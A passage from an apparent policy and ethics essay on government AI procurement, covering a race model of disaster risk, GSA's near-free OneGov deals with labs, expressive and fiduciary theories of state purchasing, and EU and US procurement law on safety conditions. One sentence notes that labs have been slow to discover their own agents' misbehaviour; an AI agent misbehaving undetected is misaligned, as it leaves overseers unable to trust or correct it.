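| Adds 0.1 to the second team's capability | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Adds 0.1 to both | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Makes losing less costly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Keeps the second team's safety at 0.4 or more | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |

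Helping the leader makes the race safer, because a bigger lead leaves more room for caution, while helping the runner-up makes it more dangerous. A government that spreads its purchases over four labs to avoid depending on one, as Michael wants, may therefore be keeping the race close. But spreading purchases could also lower *e*, because a lab that expects to keep selling if it comes second has less to fear from losing.

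The last row adds a contract condition to the original model. If the second team cannot set its safety level below 0.4, its score cannot exceed 0.5, and the leader can win with a safety level of 0.7. But a team would accept this condition only if losing the contract were worse for it than losing the race, and $100 million a year is far too little to make it so.

The number of teams matters too. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with four and 80 per cent with five, so a contract that kept a fifth lab in the race would add five points. (In one version, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and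 a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.)

Surprisingly, the model's average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when two teams can see each other's capabilities, again with *µ* and *e* at 1. If the model is right, a government that tested AI systems and let the labs see one another's results could increase the risk, although the labs already learn a good deal about one another from public benchmarks.

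None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, and it ignores how much time the labs have. In the model, money that speeds up every lab equally doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the chance of disaster. In reality, it would leave everyone less time for safety research.

### Whether the race needs public money

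The labs would almost certainly keep racing without government contracts. Anthropic lost most of its federal business after February 2026, yet its quarterly revenue rose from $4.73 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. Private investors keep funding this, although Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the government kept buying from Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic's growth does not show what would happen if the government bought from none of the labs.

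The labs could easily replace the Pentagon's money, which weakens the case for complicity but does not defeat it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this makes the Pentagon's contribution less central, just as a gun seller's contribution to a killing is less central if the killer could have bought the gun next door. On Kutz's account, officials who buy AI as their part in an effort to win the race cannot excuse themselves by saying that the race would have gone on without them.

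Defenders of the purchases can also argue that customers are better placed to reduce the risk. Officials who use the models every day know more about them, test new versions before approving them and can threaten to take their business elsewhere. They probably do learn more this way, but their record of using leverage to reduce risk is discouraging. In 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic to remove restrictions. It also took more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, so it depended on Anthropic too.

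The government's most forceful intervention that year came through export restrictions, not its purchases. In June the Commerce Department placed restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, as Business Standard reports. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. A state with such powers can stop a release without being a customer, though officials who know the models well may be better at judging when to use those powers.

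Several kinds of evidence would help show whether government buying does more to speed up the race or to control it. Figures for what the Pentagon has actually paid would measure spending better than contract ceilings do. The labs' internal plans would show whether a lab ever rescheduled a training run or shortened a round of safety tests because it won or lost a contract. OpenAI gained classified work in the same week that Anthropic lost it, so comparing how long each tested its models before and after would be informative, though far from conclusive. The most useful evidence that buying helps control the race would be a case in which something officials learned as customers led a lab to delay, change or withdraw a model. One such case would be stronger evidence than all the briefings and forecasts that the contracts promise.

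## Near-free government deals and the endorsement they confer

The Pentagon pays the labs little relative to their revenue, and civilian agencies paid almost nothing in 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other federal agencies. Under its OneGov strategy, it negotiates a single price with a supplier at which every agency can order. In August and September 2025, it made these deals with the four labs that had signed with the Pentagon. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year, Google charged $0.47 for a year, and xAI charged $0.42 for eighteen months. GSA announced that xAI would also supply engineers to help agencies use its Grok models.

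A payment of 42 cents is too small to fund an AI race. If these deals make the government partly responsible for the race's risks, it must be because they make later spending more likely, or because the government shows approval of what the labs are doing by signing them.

### One dollar per agency or per user

Reports differ on what the $1 price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals covered, and GSA itself caused the confusion. When the OpenAI deal began, GSA offered each participating agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 a year, plus sixty days of unlimited use of advanced models. GSA also described Anthropic's offer as $1 per agency, and opened it to the executive branch, Congress and the courts.

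In May 2026, however, the ordering list in GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices as $1 per user. By August, GSA's *OneGov IT* listed OpenAI at $1 per agency again and Anthropic still at $1 per user. Will (2026) also reported a per-user price for Anthropic in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

OpenAI's price was probably always $1 per agency, and the May entry was a mistake. GSA announced Anthropic's price as $1 per agency, but by 2026 it was $1 per user, either because the terms changed or because the announcement was loosely worded. The difference matters to a department with 100,000 users, which would owe either $1 or $100,000, but it hardly affects the AI race. Charging $1 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to OneGov's AI tools would bring in $3.5 million, less than 4 per cent of the most that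 one lab can earn in a year under its Pentagon agreement.

### From a dollar to metered use

OpenAI was the first to charge more than a nominal price. Since 1 October 2026, agencies have paid for the tokens, or short pieces of text, that its models read and write. They pay half the list price for 27 months, with no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment (GSA, 2026). The company is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which makes about 23 million people eligible (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

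Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40 per cent discount. Google has kept its original price and has extended its deal twice, most recently after it expired in mid-November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The table gives the prices listed on 25 November in GSA's *Buy SI*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current name for AI. Perplexity is a search company whose product runs several other companies' models.

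| Supplier | Earlier price | Current price | Lasts until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency, later per user | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | All levels of government |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal only |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal only |
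| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal only |

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) puts the saving to government at $1 billion but gives no period or method for the estimate. If the saving comes from a 40 per cent discount, the same use would cost $2.5 billion at list price, and governments would pay $1.5 billion.

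This assumes that the whole saving comes from the 40 per cent discount and that Anthropic measured it against its list price. If the billion covers the full agreement, which lasts about 27 months, governments would pay roughly $670 million a year. That would be more than six times the $100 million average annual ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, but only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the billion covers a single year, they would pay about 2 per cent of that revenue. The lower estimate is at least plausible, because it is not far above the roughly $500 million that Anthropic had expected from the public sector in 2026. But it is still a seller's forecast in an announcement promoting the sale, and no agency has promised to spend any of it.

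A reported saving also doesn't necessarily mean lower spending. An agency that doubles its use because the price has fallen records a bigger saving, but its bill may rise too. GSA says its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. The government would probably never have bought licences for many of those employees at full price, so much of the $1.4 billion is money it would not have spent anyway.

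### Whether the introductory offer worked

GSA describes the first deals as a trial. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try new tools before committing to a long acquisition. A trial is risky because the customer may no longer be able to leave when it ends. Federal procurement rules warn agencies about "buying in", where a seller bids below cost and expects to recover the loss on later contracts.

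In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks the deals tie agencies to one product through habit, though they may not do so technically, because moving months of work to another system is such a nuisance. If asked to destroy a Claude account full of projects, Tillipman said, "I would weep." In a March paper, Tillipman predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power when the deals came up for renewal.

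The renewals have gone better than that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices rose steeply from a dollar, but agencies got large discounts and can stop buying whenever they like. Two of the four labs have not raised their prices. Tillipman's worry still has some force because the published terms fix the discount but not the list price. Under the flat one-dollar price, an employee who used ChatGPT all day also cost the agency nothing extra, but now that use is metered, habits formed in the cheap year add to the bill. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" and cites analysts who find metered costs hard to predict, partly because a few heavy users can account for much of the total.

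Did the low price create the demand? By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. Anthropic's figures are better evidence because they measure use rather than access. About 500 federal, state and local organizations now use Claude, weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February, and use in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

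Federal use might have grown about as fast at ordinary prices as it did at a dollar. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew almost 22-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and most of that came from customers who never had a dollar deal. The eightfold rise in users since February is more impressive, because revenue did not quite quadruple between the first and third quarters and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude at the end of February. But growth in users is not directly comparable to growth in revenue, and Anthropic does not give the number of users it started from. The offer probably brought the tools into offices sooner, though how much of the later spending it caused is unknown.

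### What a government gives when it pays almost nothing

A lab that sells to the government for a dollar benefits as staff get used to its product and as the product gains security approval. FedRAMP, the federal programme, certifies cloud services as secure enough for government data, and GSA advises agencies to build on approvals that other agencies have already granted, so work done for one customer makes the next sale easier. Anthropic's government version became generally available at FedRAMP's "High" level on 30 September, a month before the company began charging by use. That approval depends on a separate review, but the dollar deal gave both sides a reason to complete it.

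Government customers also serve as references. In its October announcement, Anthropic told prospective buyers about a pilot with 34 developers in Utah's state agencies and about a federal security team that used Claude to find and patch a serious flaw in about two days. A cautious official in another state may well find these examples more persuasive than an advertisement.

Anthropic showed the value of public standing most clearly when it was about to lose its own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the company argued the ban could cost it billions in revenue. One-dollar fees could not add up to that much. Some of the loss would have come from agencies that bought on other terms, and some from the private contractors whose business Anthropic also feared losing.

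### When a purchase expresses approval

Officials openly tied the deals to American leadership in AI. When xAI joined, Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, linked access to AI with "President Trump's promise that America will win the global AI race". Michael Rigas, then GSA's acting administrator, said of the OpenAI deal that the government's effective use of AI was "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader". Amodei said that Anthropic's deal would help the federal workforce "maintain our competitive advantage".

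A government's purchase may itself express approval, or the approval may be only in the press release. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes gave the standard philosophical account of such questions in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). They argue that actions express attitudes as well as having effects, and that states, like people, ought to express the right attitudes in what they do. On their view, what an act expresses depends on the best public interpretation of it, given its context, the community's conventions and the reasons on offer, rather than on what the agent intended or what most onlookers think. A guest who wears a party hat to a funeral expresses disrespect even if he means none, and a law that segregated schools by race expressed contempt for Black citizens even if some of the legislators who voted for it felt none.

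One reply is that buying office software is not an endorsement. Nobody thinks a city that buys buses approves of everything the manufacturer does. GSA's August list contained 23 discounts, with Claude between Amazon's cloud services and Box's file storage, and a place on such a list would naturally be read as showing only that the product met the conditions for sale. On Anderson and Pildes's account this is a good reply, because the conventions of ordinary buying are part of the context, and by those conventions a purchase means very little. The reply holds for a manager who orders ChatGPT to summarize letters.

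It is less help to the officials who announced the deals, because they gave the purchases a meaning that ordinary buying lacks. The price also matters. When a buyer pays full price, the money explains why the seller agreed. When the price is a dollar, both sides know that the lab wants something besides money, and public praise from the government is one of the things it gets. A defender could fairly answer that free samples are common and that GSA's press office flatters every supplier, but governments rarely tell suppliers of free samples that their product will help the country win a race.

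GSA also treated removal from its lists as a statement. On 27 February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA took the company off its main purchasing schedule and its AI testing platform. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said that "GSA stands with the President" and spoke of working with partners "who fit the bill". The removal doesn't imply that GSA approved of every supplier still on the schedule, but it is harder for an agency to maintain that its lists have no political meaning after using one to make a political statement.

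After a judge suspended the ban in March, GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's listing in a short notice that cited the court's order and offered no praise. Because the court had just required the listing, it showed little more than GSA's compliance. In October, GSA freely signed a new agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon, with an appeals court's permission, was still treating the company as a supply chain risk. If purchases show the attitude of the United States, the country both approved and disapproved of Anthropic that month. It seems more accurate to attribute the approval to particular agencies and officials, which makes it harder to attribute to citizens.

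### Approval without money

Even sincere approval may not amount to complicity. A famous English case on this point is *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951). The American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins was allowed into Britain on condition that he did not work there. Herbert Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, bought a ticket to hear him play and published an enthusiastic report of the concert. The court upheld Wilcox's conviction for aiding and abetting the breach because his presence had encouraged it. The Lord Chief Justice remarked that booing might have been some evidence in Wilcox's favour. The ticket price was trivial, and Hawkins would surely have played without him.

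Like Wilcox, GSA paid a trivial sum and published an enthusiastic notice about something that would have gone ahead anyway. But Wilcox applauded the unlawful act itself, whereas GSA's officials praised useful software and American leadership, not the act of imposing risk by racing. Rigas was talking about leadership in using AI, which is compatible with asking developers to slow down. Gruenbaum's remark comes closer to encouraging the race itself, as a spectator at an illegal street race does when he shouts for one driver to win, even if he sincerely hopes that nobody gets hurt.

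The accounts of complicity already described treat such encouragement differently. For Lepora and Goodin, condoning a wrong is complicity only if it also contributes to the wrong, for example by encouraging the wrongdoer or making others less likely to object. Labs with billions in quarterly revenue hardly need encouragement from GSA. The effect on everyone else might be larger, since people who hear their government describe AI development as a race to be won may be slower to ask whether anyone should be racing. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no good evidence for it. On Kutz's account, the remarks matter because they suggest that some officials saw the purchases as their part in a national effort to win, and so had the participatory intention he requires. But press releases are poor evidence of intentions, and officials may simply have repeated the administration's slogans.

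Matthew Adler's *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000) argues that what a law or official act expresses has no basic moral importance. On his view, the government's praise for the labs matters only through things like its effects on people, and should count for little if those effects are slight. This seems too dismissive. If a government publicly cheered a foreign massacre that it had no power to influence, it would do something wrong even if the cheering changed nothing. But it would be odd to call that government an accomplice to the massacre, because its wrong would be separate and less serious.

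Officials who celebrate the AI race when announcing near-free deals, despite knowing the labs' warnings about its danger, can be criticized for doing so. That alone does not make them accomplices in imposing the risk, unless their approval helped to sustain it or showed that they had joined in. This fault is unusually easy to correct, because an agency can buy a chatbot and say in the same press release that it thinks the companies are moving too fast.

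## Why a state may owe stricter conditions than a private buyer

People don't generally expect a bank to comment on the AI race when it buys a chatbot. If a government agency should do more, by commenting on the race or by attaching safety conditions to its contract, the reason must be some difference between states and private buyers. A safety condition here is a contract term about how a lab develops its models, such as a requirement for an outside audit of its tests before each release. The term doesn't include limits on how the buyer may use the finished product.

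A state might owe stricter conditions than a private buyer for five reasons. It spends money that people must pay, acts in their name, has a duty to protect them, has buying power that most firms lack, and regulates the companies it buys from. Each reason supports a separate argument, and these lead to different duties.

### Compelled money

A government owes taxpayers a better justification for an AI contract than a bank owes its customers, who can move their accounts, or its shareholders, who can sell. Taxpayers cannot withdraw their money, and their claim to a justification is stronger because the spending may add to the risks they face from the AI race.

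Both premises are plausible, though the contrast with the bank is one of degree, since someone who saves through a workplace pension may have little say in what the fund buys. But the premises alone don't support safety conditions. A taxpayer who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy is also forced to pay, and could object just as fairly to paying extra for a safety audit. Compulsion gives the state a reason to spend carefully and explain its decisions. It is a reason for safety conditions only if separate evidence shows that they reduce the risk enough to justify their price.

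### Acting in the citizens' name

A ministry also buys in its citizens' name. In *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel argue that when public institutions make a decision consistent with citizens' perspectives, citizens share responsibility for it. This need not mean blame. Volokh's critical review, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026), quotes them as saying that a citizen ought to take some responsibility for such a decision and "cannot remain indifferent to it". If officials make citizens responsible for a purchase, they should buy only on terms that citizens can fairly be held responsible for. Buying unconditionally from a lab that wrongly endangers the public seems to fail that test, so officials should insist on better terms.

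It is hard to work out what citizens are responsible for. On Dorfman and Harel's theory, officials act in the public's name because elected politicians can guide and correct them. A contractor has an "arena of permissibility" in which it may decide for itself, and the public is responsible for choosing and monitoring the contractor but not for those decisions. A lab's decisions about training its general models fall well inside that arena, so citizens would be responsible for the choice of lab but not for the lab's shortcuts. Oddly, a safety condition would make them responsible for more, because their officials would have approved the standard the lab works to. Dorfman and Harel would hardly see this as a reason to avoid conditions, since they count the loss of public control as one of the drawbacks of using private firms.

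Volokh doubts that a government can act in its citizens' name at all. If a friend studies your tastes and still buys you the wrong present, you didn't make that choice, and a government has to choose for millions of people who disagree with one another. This is a good objection to the claim that citizens are the authors of the purchase. It is a weaker objection to the claim that officials owe them care, because someone who signs for you owes you care even when you would have chosen differently.

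In *The Privatized State*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2024) takes a stricter view of reasons, holding that officials must act on public considerations and not merely produce an authorized result. Volokh recounts her example of WorkOpts, a firm that delivered welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least a tenth of them in jobs. Its parent company also required an 8 per cent profit, and caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. WorkOpts met its contracts, but in Cordelli's view it did not act in the government's name, because it decided how to treat people partly for profit.

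A lab whose model decided benefit claims would be in much the same position as WorkOpts, but a lab that trains a general model for the world market would not, because nobody has asked it to act for the public. Cordelli's theory therefore gives a government strong reasons to control how a contractor delivers a public service, but much weaker reasons to control how a supplier trains its models. Doing the work in-house does not fully solve the problem either. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by civil servants faces similar problems of legitimacy.

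### The duty to protect

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or guardian, who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. In *Fiduciary Government*, Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues trace the idea that governments are fiduciaries to Plato, who thought of public officials as guardians. In 1879 the US Supreme Court called the power of governing "a trust committed by the people to the government".

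Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent have turned the idea into a theory of public law. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2016) holds that a state's actions must always be interpretable as done in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to its power. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) argues that the state's irresistible power gives it a duty to provide equal security under the rule of law. The state owes this duty to noncitizens under its power as well as to citizens, though a duty to people abroad may need a separate argument.

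Applied to AI, the argument is that a state, as a fiduciary for everyone it governs, must use its powers to protect them from serious dangers such as race risk. It should therefore do what it reasonably can to make the labs it deals with safer, including through its contracts, whereas a bank has no comparable duty to the public.

Suppose a guardian buys a child's coat from a factory that is polluting the child's drinking water. The coat itself is fine, and another customer might buy one without hesitation, but the guardian has a special reason to object to the pollution. Still, the guardian's main duty is to get the water cleaned, and merely boycotting the coats would be a poor way to carry it out. Likewise, the state has a duty to protect people from race risk whether or not it buys anything. That duty supports regulation first, and safety conditions where they would help.

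Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob argue that a fiduciary must do more than protect its beneficiaries. It must also deliberate in the right way, which includes looking for new information about their interests. If so, a ministry that never looked into the dangers of the AI race would fail in its duty even if its purchase did no harm. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that fiduciary law does not regulate private thoughts, and they emphasize public justification instead. On their view, the ministry would fail in its duty if it had no adequate public justification to give. Leib and Galoob also think it an open question whether fiduciary theory explains administrative law, the field to which purchasing belongs. But one can accept that a state must protect its people without accepting that it is literally their trustee.

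### Buying power and the regulator's judgment

Someone who can greatly reduce a danger to others with only a modest sacrifice should usually do so. If the state can do this through its purchases from AI labs and a private buyer such as a bank can't, the state has a duty that the bank lacks. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military.

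A state's influence as a buyer is probably much greater over how models are used than over how they are developed. A lab can relax a chatbot's refusals for one customer without changing its other products. Delaying a new model for an audit delays it for everyone, and public contracts are probably too small a part of the lab's revenue to make that worthwhile. The argument from buying power also applies to private buyers, so a large bank, which has more buying power than a small town's council, would have the stronger duty.

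A state differs more clearly from a private buyer in its role as regulator. A regulator has to judge companies impartially, but a customer that depends on a company has a reason to go easy on it. Because a state is both regulator and customer, it should avoid becoming dependent on the labs. A bank doesn't regulate the labs, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid depending on them.

Cordelli describes how a government becomes more dependent as it outsources more, because skilled staff leave for better-paid private jobs and it loses the information it needs to choose contractors and enforce their contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a report that commanders relied so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. A buyer's priorities may also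 affect how it judges risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum, quoted in a University of Oxford comment (2026), states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon does not regulate the labs, but a government that accepts this reasoning for its own purchases may find it awkward to ask its suppliers to slow down.

Volokh objects to Cordelli that you can judge a house painter's work without being able to paint. But you can see a painted wall, whereas an official cannot see whether a lab skipped a safety test. A government that buys AI can still act against a supplier, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. However, the Pentagon was already replacing Claude by then, which made it easier for the government to risk offending Anthropic.

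This argument supports keeping purchasing staff out of regulatory decisions and preserving the government's ability to change suppliers. It does not directly support safety conditions, and it may conflict with reducing the risks of the AI race, since buying from several labs can keep the race close.

### The case against stricter conditions

Taxpayers are entitled to value for money, and conditions cost money. Volokh says that some firm will accept almost any term if the price is right, but that price may be too high. Cordelli attributes to the philosopher Joseph Heath the view that efficiency, meaning the correction of market failures, should mainly guide the state's role in the economy. Heath's standard would rule out conditions that achieve nothing, but it would allow effective ones because the risk from the AI race is itself a market failure. The price of a model leaves out the danger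 to people who never bought it.

A more serious objection is that officials can use contracts to make policy that the legislature never passed. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told reporters that no company would dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare. The same principle should restrain officials. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for all its contracts for AI capabilities, would have let the government use the systems for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA had dropped that licence from a revised draft by June. An agency that can propose and withdraw such a rule without a vote in Congress could do the same with a safety rule. But this objection applies only when officials act alone, because legislatures can write contract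 conditions into law themselves.

Tillipman adds that contracts bind only the parties who sign them. A safety rule worth having should bind every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. This is right, and a legislature ready to pass such a law should do so. If no law is coming, a contract condition may be the next best thing, much as an employer who favours a higher minimum wage can pay it before Parliament requires it. The analogy is imperfect because a condition that slows only the most careful lab could let a less careful one take the lead.

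Strict terms might also leave the state with worse tools or careless vendors. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was talking about restrictions on use, and a buyer that rejects all of them drives away vendors who insist on some. Safety conditions should instead favour careful labs, which already come closest to meeting them, but only if the buyer can check compliance. Otherwise a careless lab can sign the same promise and ignore it. Labs have been slow to discover their own agents' misbehaviour, which suggests that self-certification would be worth little. If the lab with the best model refuses the conditions, a ministry that summarizes letters can make do with another model, but an agency that defends hospitals against cyberattacks would give up more by switching.

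### Who should set the limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced a good argument for public control over how the state uses AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. People who answer to voters should make decisions about public power, and a vendor's executives don't answer to voters.

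Dorfman and Harel's *The Case Against Privatization* supports the same conclusion. It argues that private fighters cannot truly execute a state's decision to use force, even if they follow its orders. By that reasoning, giving a vendor the final say over military operations would be even harder to justify.

None of this gives the defence secretary unlimited discretion. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules, because restrictions in a contract stop applying when the government changes supplier. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse.

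The argument for denying vendors control over use also indirectly supports a public duty to set conditions on development. The support is only indirect because training a model is a private act, not an exercise of public power. But the argument rests on the principle that unelected executives should not settle questions that so deeply affect everyone else. How much risk of catastrophe to accept is such a question, and it affects more people than most military missions do. Anyone who objects to Amodei deciding what surveillance is acceptable should therefore also object to him and Altman setting the acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

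This supports a public right to decide, which a legislature could exercise through general law or contract conditions. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify what companies must build into the systems they sell to the government, though that concerns the product more than the AI race. A legislature might also consider the risk and decide to impose no requirements. But officials who insist on democratic control over the use of a model cannot consistently treat the danger of developing it as purely the vendor's business.

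### A bank and a ministry buy the same model

Suppose a bank and a ministry each pay a lab $10 million a year for the use of the same model to summarize letters. For another $500,000, the lab offers each buyer a contract term requiring an outside reviewer to examine the safety tests on the lab's next model before release. Both buyers have read the lab's risk report, and their payments help the lab equally, so any ordinary duty not to contribute knowingly to a wrong applies to both. The five arguments concern what the ministry may owe beyond that duty.

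| Argument | The bank's duty | The ministry's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled money | Justify the cost to customers and shareholders, who can leave | Justify paying or refusing to taxpayers, who cannot |
| Acting in citizens' name | None to citizens in general | Choose for public reasons and let elected politicians correct the choice |
| Duty to protect | No special duty to the public | Pay for the review if it would reduce the danger enough, and press for regulation |
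| Buying power | The same as the ministry's | The same as the bank's, unless agencies buy together |
| Regulator's judgment | None | Stay able to leave, and keep buyers out of decisions about regulating the lab |

If another customer has already paid for the review, the ministry's $500,000 would add no safety, and the ministry should keep the money. But suppose nobody has paid, and the lab has agreed to delay the release if the reviewer finds a serious fault. Then the ministry has a reason to pay that the bank lacks, and it should pay even if the reviewed model will summarize letters no better than the old one.

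## Green and ethical procurement as models for conditions on AI purchases

Governments could set safety conditions for AI labs using methods from green and ethical procurement, which uses public contracts to pursue environmental and social aims. In *Buying Social Justice* (2007), the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden traces the practice to the nineteenth century. President Martin Van Buren set a ten-hour working day on federal public works in 1840, and in 1891 the House of Commons resolved that government contractors should pay the wages current in their trades. Later governments also used contracts to fight discrimination. Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring, generally across the whole company and not only for staff working on the government contract.

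That order is an encouraging precedent for people who want to influence how a lab develops models that the government may never buy. But President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows that a later president can undo conditions set by executive order.

### Where a buyer can attach a condition

A city that wants ethical coffee in its offices can act at four stages. It can exclude a bidder convicted of using child labour. It can specify organic coffee and reject any bid that offers something else. It can give extra points to bids with fair-trade coffee, though a cheaper bid may still win. Or it can add a contract term that binds the winner, such as a duty to report where the beans come from.

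In the European Union, Directive 2014/24/EU regulates all four stages for most large public contracts. Its grounds for exclusion mainly concern wrongdoing, such as fraud, corruption or "grave professional misconduct". Specifications, scoring criteria and contract terms must each be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning the goods or services the authority is buying.

The EU's Court of Justice worked out much of this requirement before the directive existed. *Concordia Bus* (2002) concerned a Helsinki tender that gave extra points to bus operators whose vehicles made less noise and emitted less nitrogen oxide. The city's own bus company won, and a losing bidder complained that hardly anyone else could offer such buses. The court upheld the criteria, ruling that a buyer may score environmental benefits that bring it no direct economic gain, so long as the criteria are linked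 to the contract, appear in the tender documents, do not give the buyer unlimited discretion and do not discriminate.

In the *Max Havelaar* case (2012), the Dutch province of North Holland wanted coffee machines stocked with organic and fair-trade products. The court accepted that fair-trade origin can count in scoring, even though it doesn't change how the coffee tastes. But it rejected the province's reliance on particular labels without spelling out the standards behind them, and its requirement that bidders show they were socially responsible businesses. The 2014 directive similarly allows conditions linked to "the specific process of production", even if the process doesn't physically change the product, but it doesn't allow a buyer to require that bidders have a general policy of corporate responsibility.

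### Whether a lab's next model is part of the purchase

Requiring an outside audit of how a lab trained and tested the model on sale should pass the European test. Training is how the model is produced, and the audit would check that process roughly as fair-trade certification checks how coffee is produced.

A condition on how the lab develops its next model is harder to link to the contract. Agencies usually buy access to a service, and the lab replaces the model behind it every few months. If the contract covers those replacements, the agency is buying the next model too, so the link is plausible. It is much weaker if the contract covers only one named version.

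A purchase condition covering models that the lab never sells to the authority would probably fail in court. The closest case is *EVN Wienstrom* (2003), in which an Austrian authority awarded 45 per cent of the marks in an electricity tender for renewable supply. The European Court of Justice accepted that weight but objected that the authority scored how much renewable power bidders could supply beyond what the authority would use, which concerned their sales to other customers. A rule about all of a lab's models looks similar. This limit on conditions is serious, because much of the danger in the AI race comes from unreleased models.

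One way round it is to argue that a lab's precautions with an unreleased model are part of the production process if that model helped to build the one on sale. Labs increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. No court has ruled on this argument, and a judge might well find it too clever, since by the same reasoning nearly everything a lab does is part of making its product.

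The European Commission announced a revision of the procurement rules in its work programme for 2026. A future law could loosen the link requirement, but authorities must apply the 2014 rules until new ones take effect.

### American limits

American law has no identical requirement, but federal agencies may impose restrictive conditions only as far as their needs require or a law authorizes. An agency can fairly say that it needs a model that stays within its instructions, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs the lab to take care with a different model.

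Presidents have sometimes imposed broader conditions on contractors. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let Jimmy Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines, reasoning that this would help the government buy economically. In 2022, however, another appeals court held that Joe Biden had probably exceeded the same power by requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19. An order requiring safety audits for every lab that sells to the government would fall somewhere between these cases. Congress could remove the legal doubt by statute.

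Federal law can also limit the conditions that states and cities put on their purchases. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. These companies could still win contracts in some cases, such as when every acceptable rival's bid was more than 10 per cent higher. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma and gave the president discretion over them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it interfered with that discretion, even though the law covered only the state's choice of suppliers.

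*Crosby* doesn't prevent California from asking for an audit before it buys a chatbot. The ruling would matter if Congress set up a federal system for managing AI risk and a state's purchasing rule interfered with that system. A state would be safest if its condition applied only to the models it buys. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court had already stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was punishing the companies' general conduct rather than protecting its interests as a customer.

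### What green purchasing has achieved

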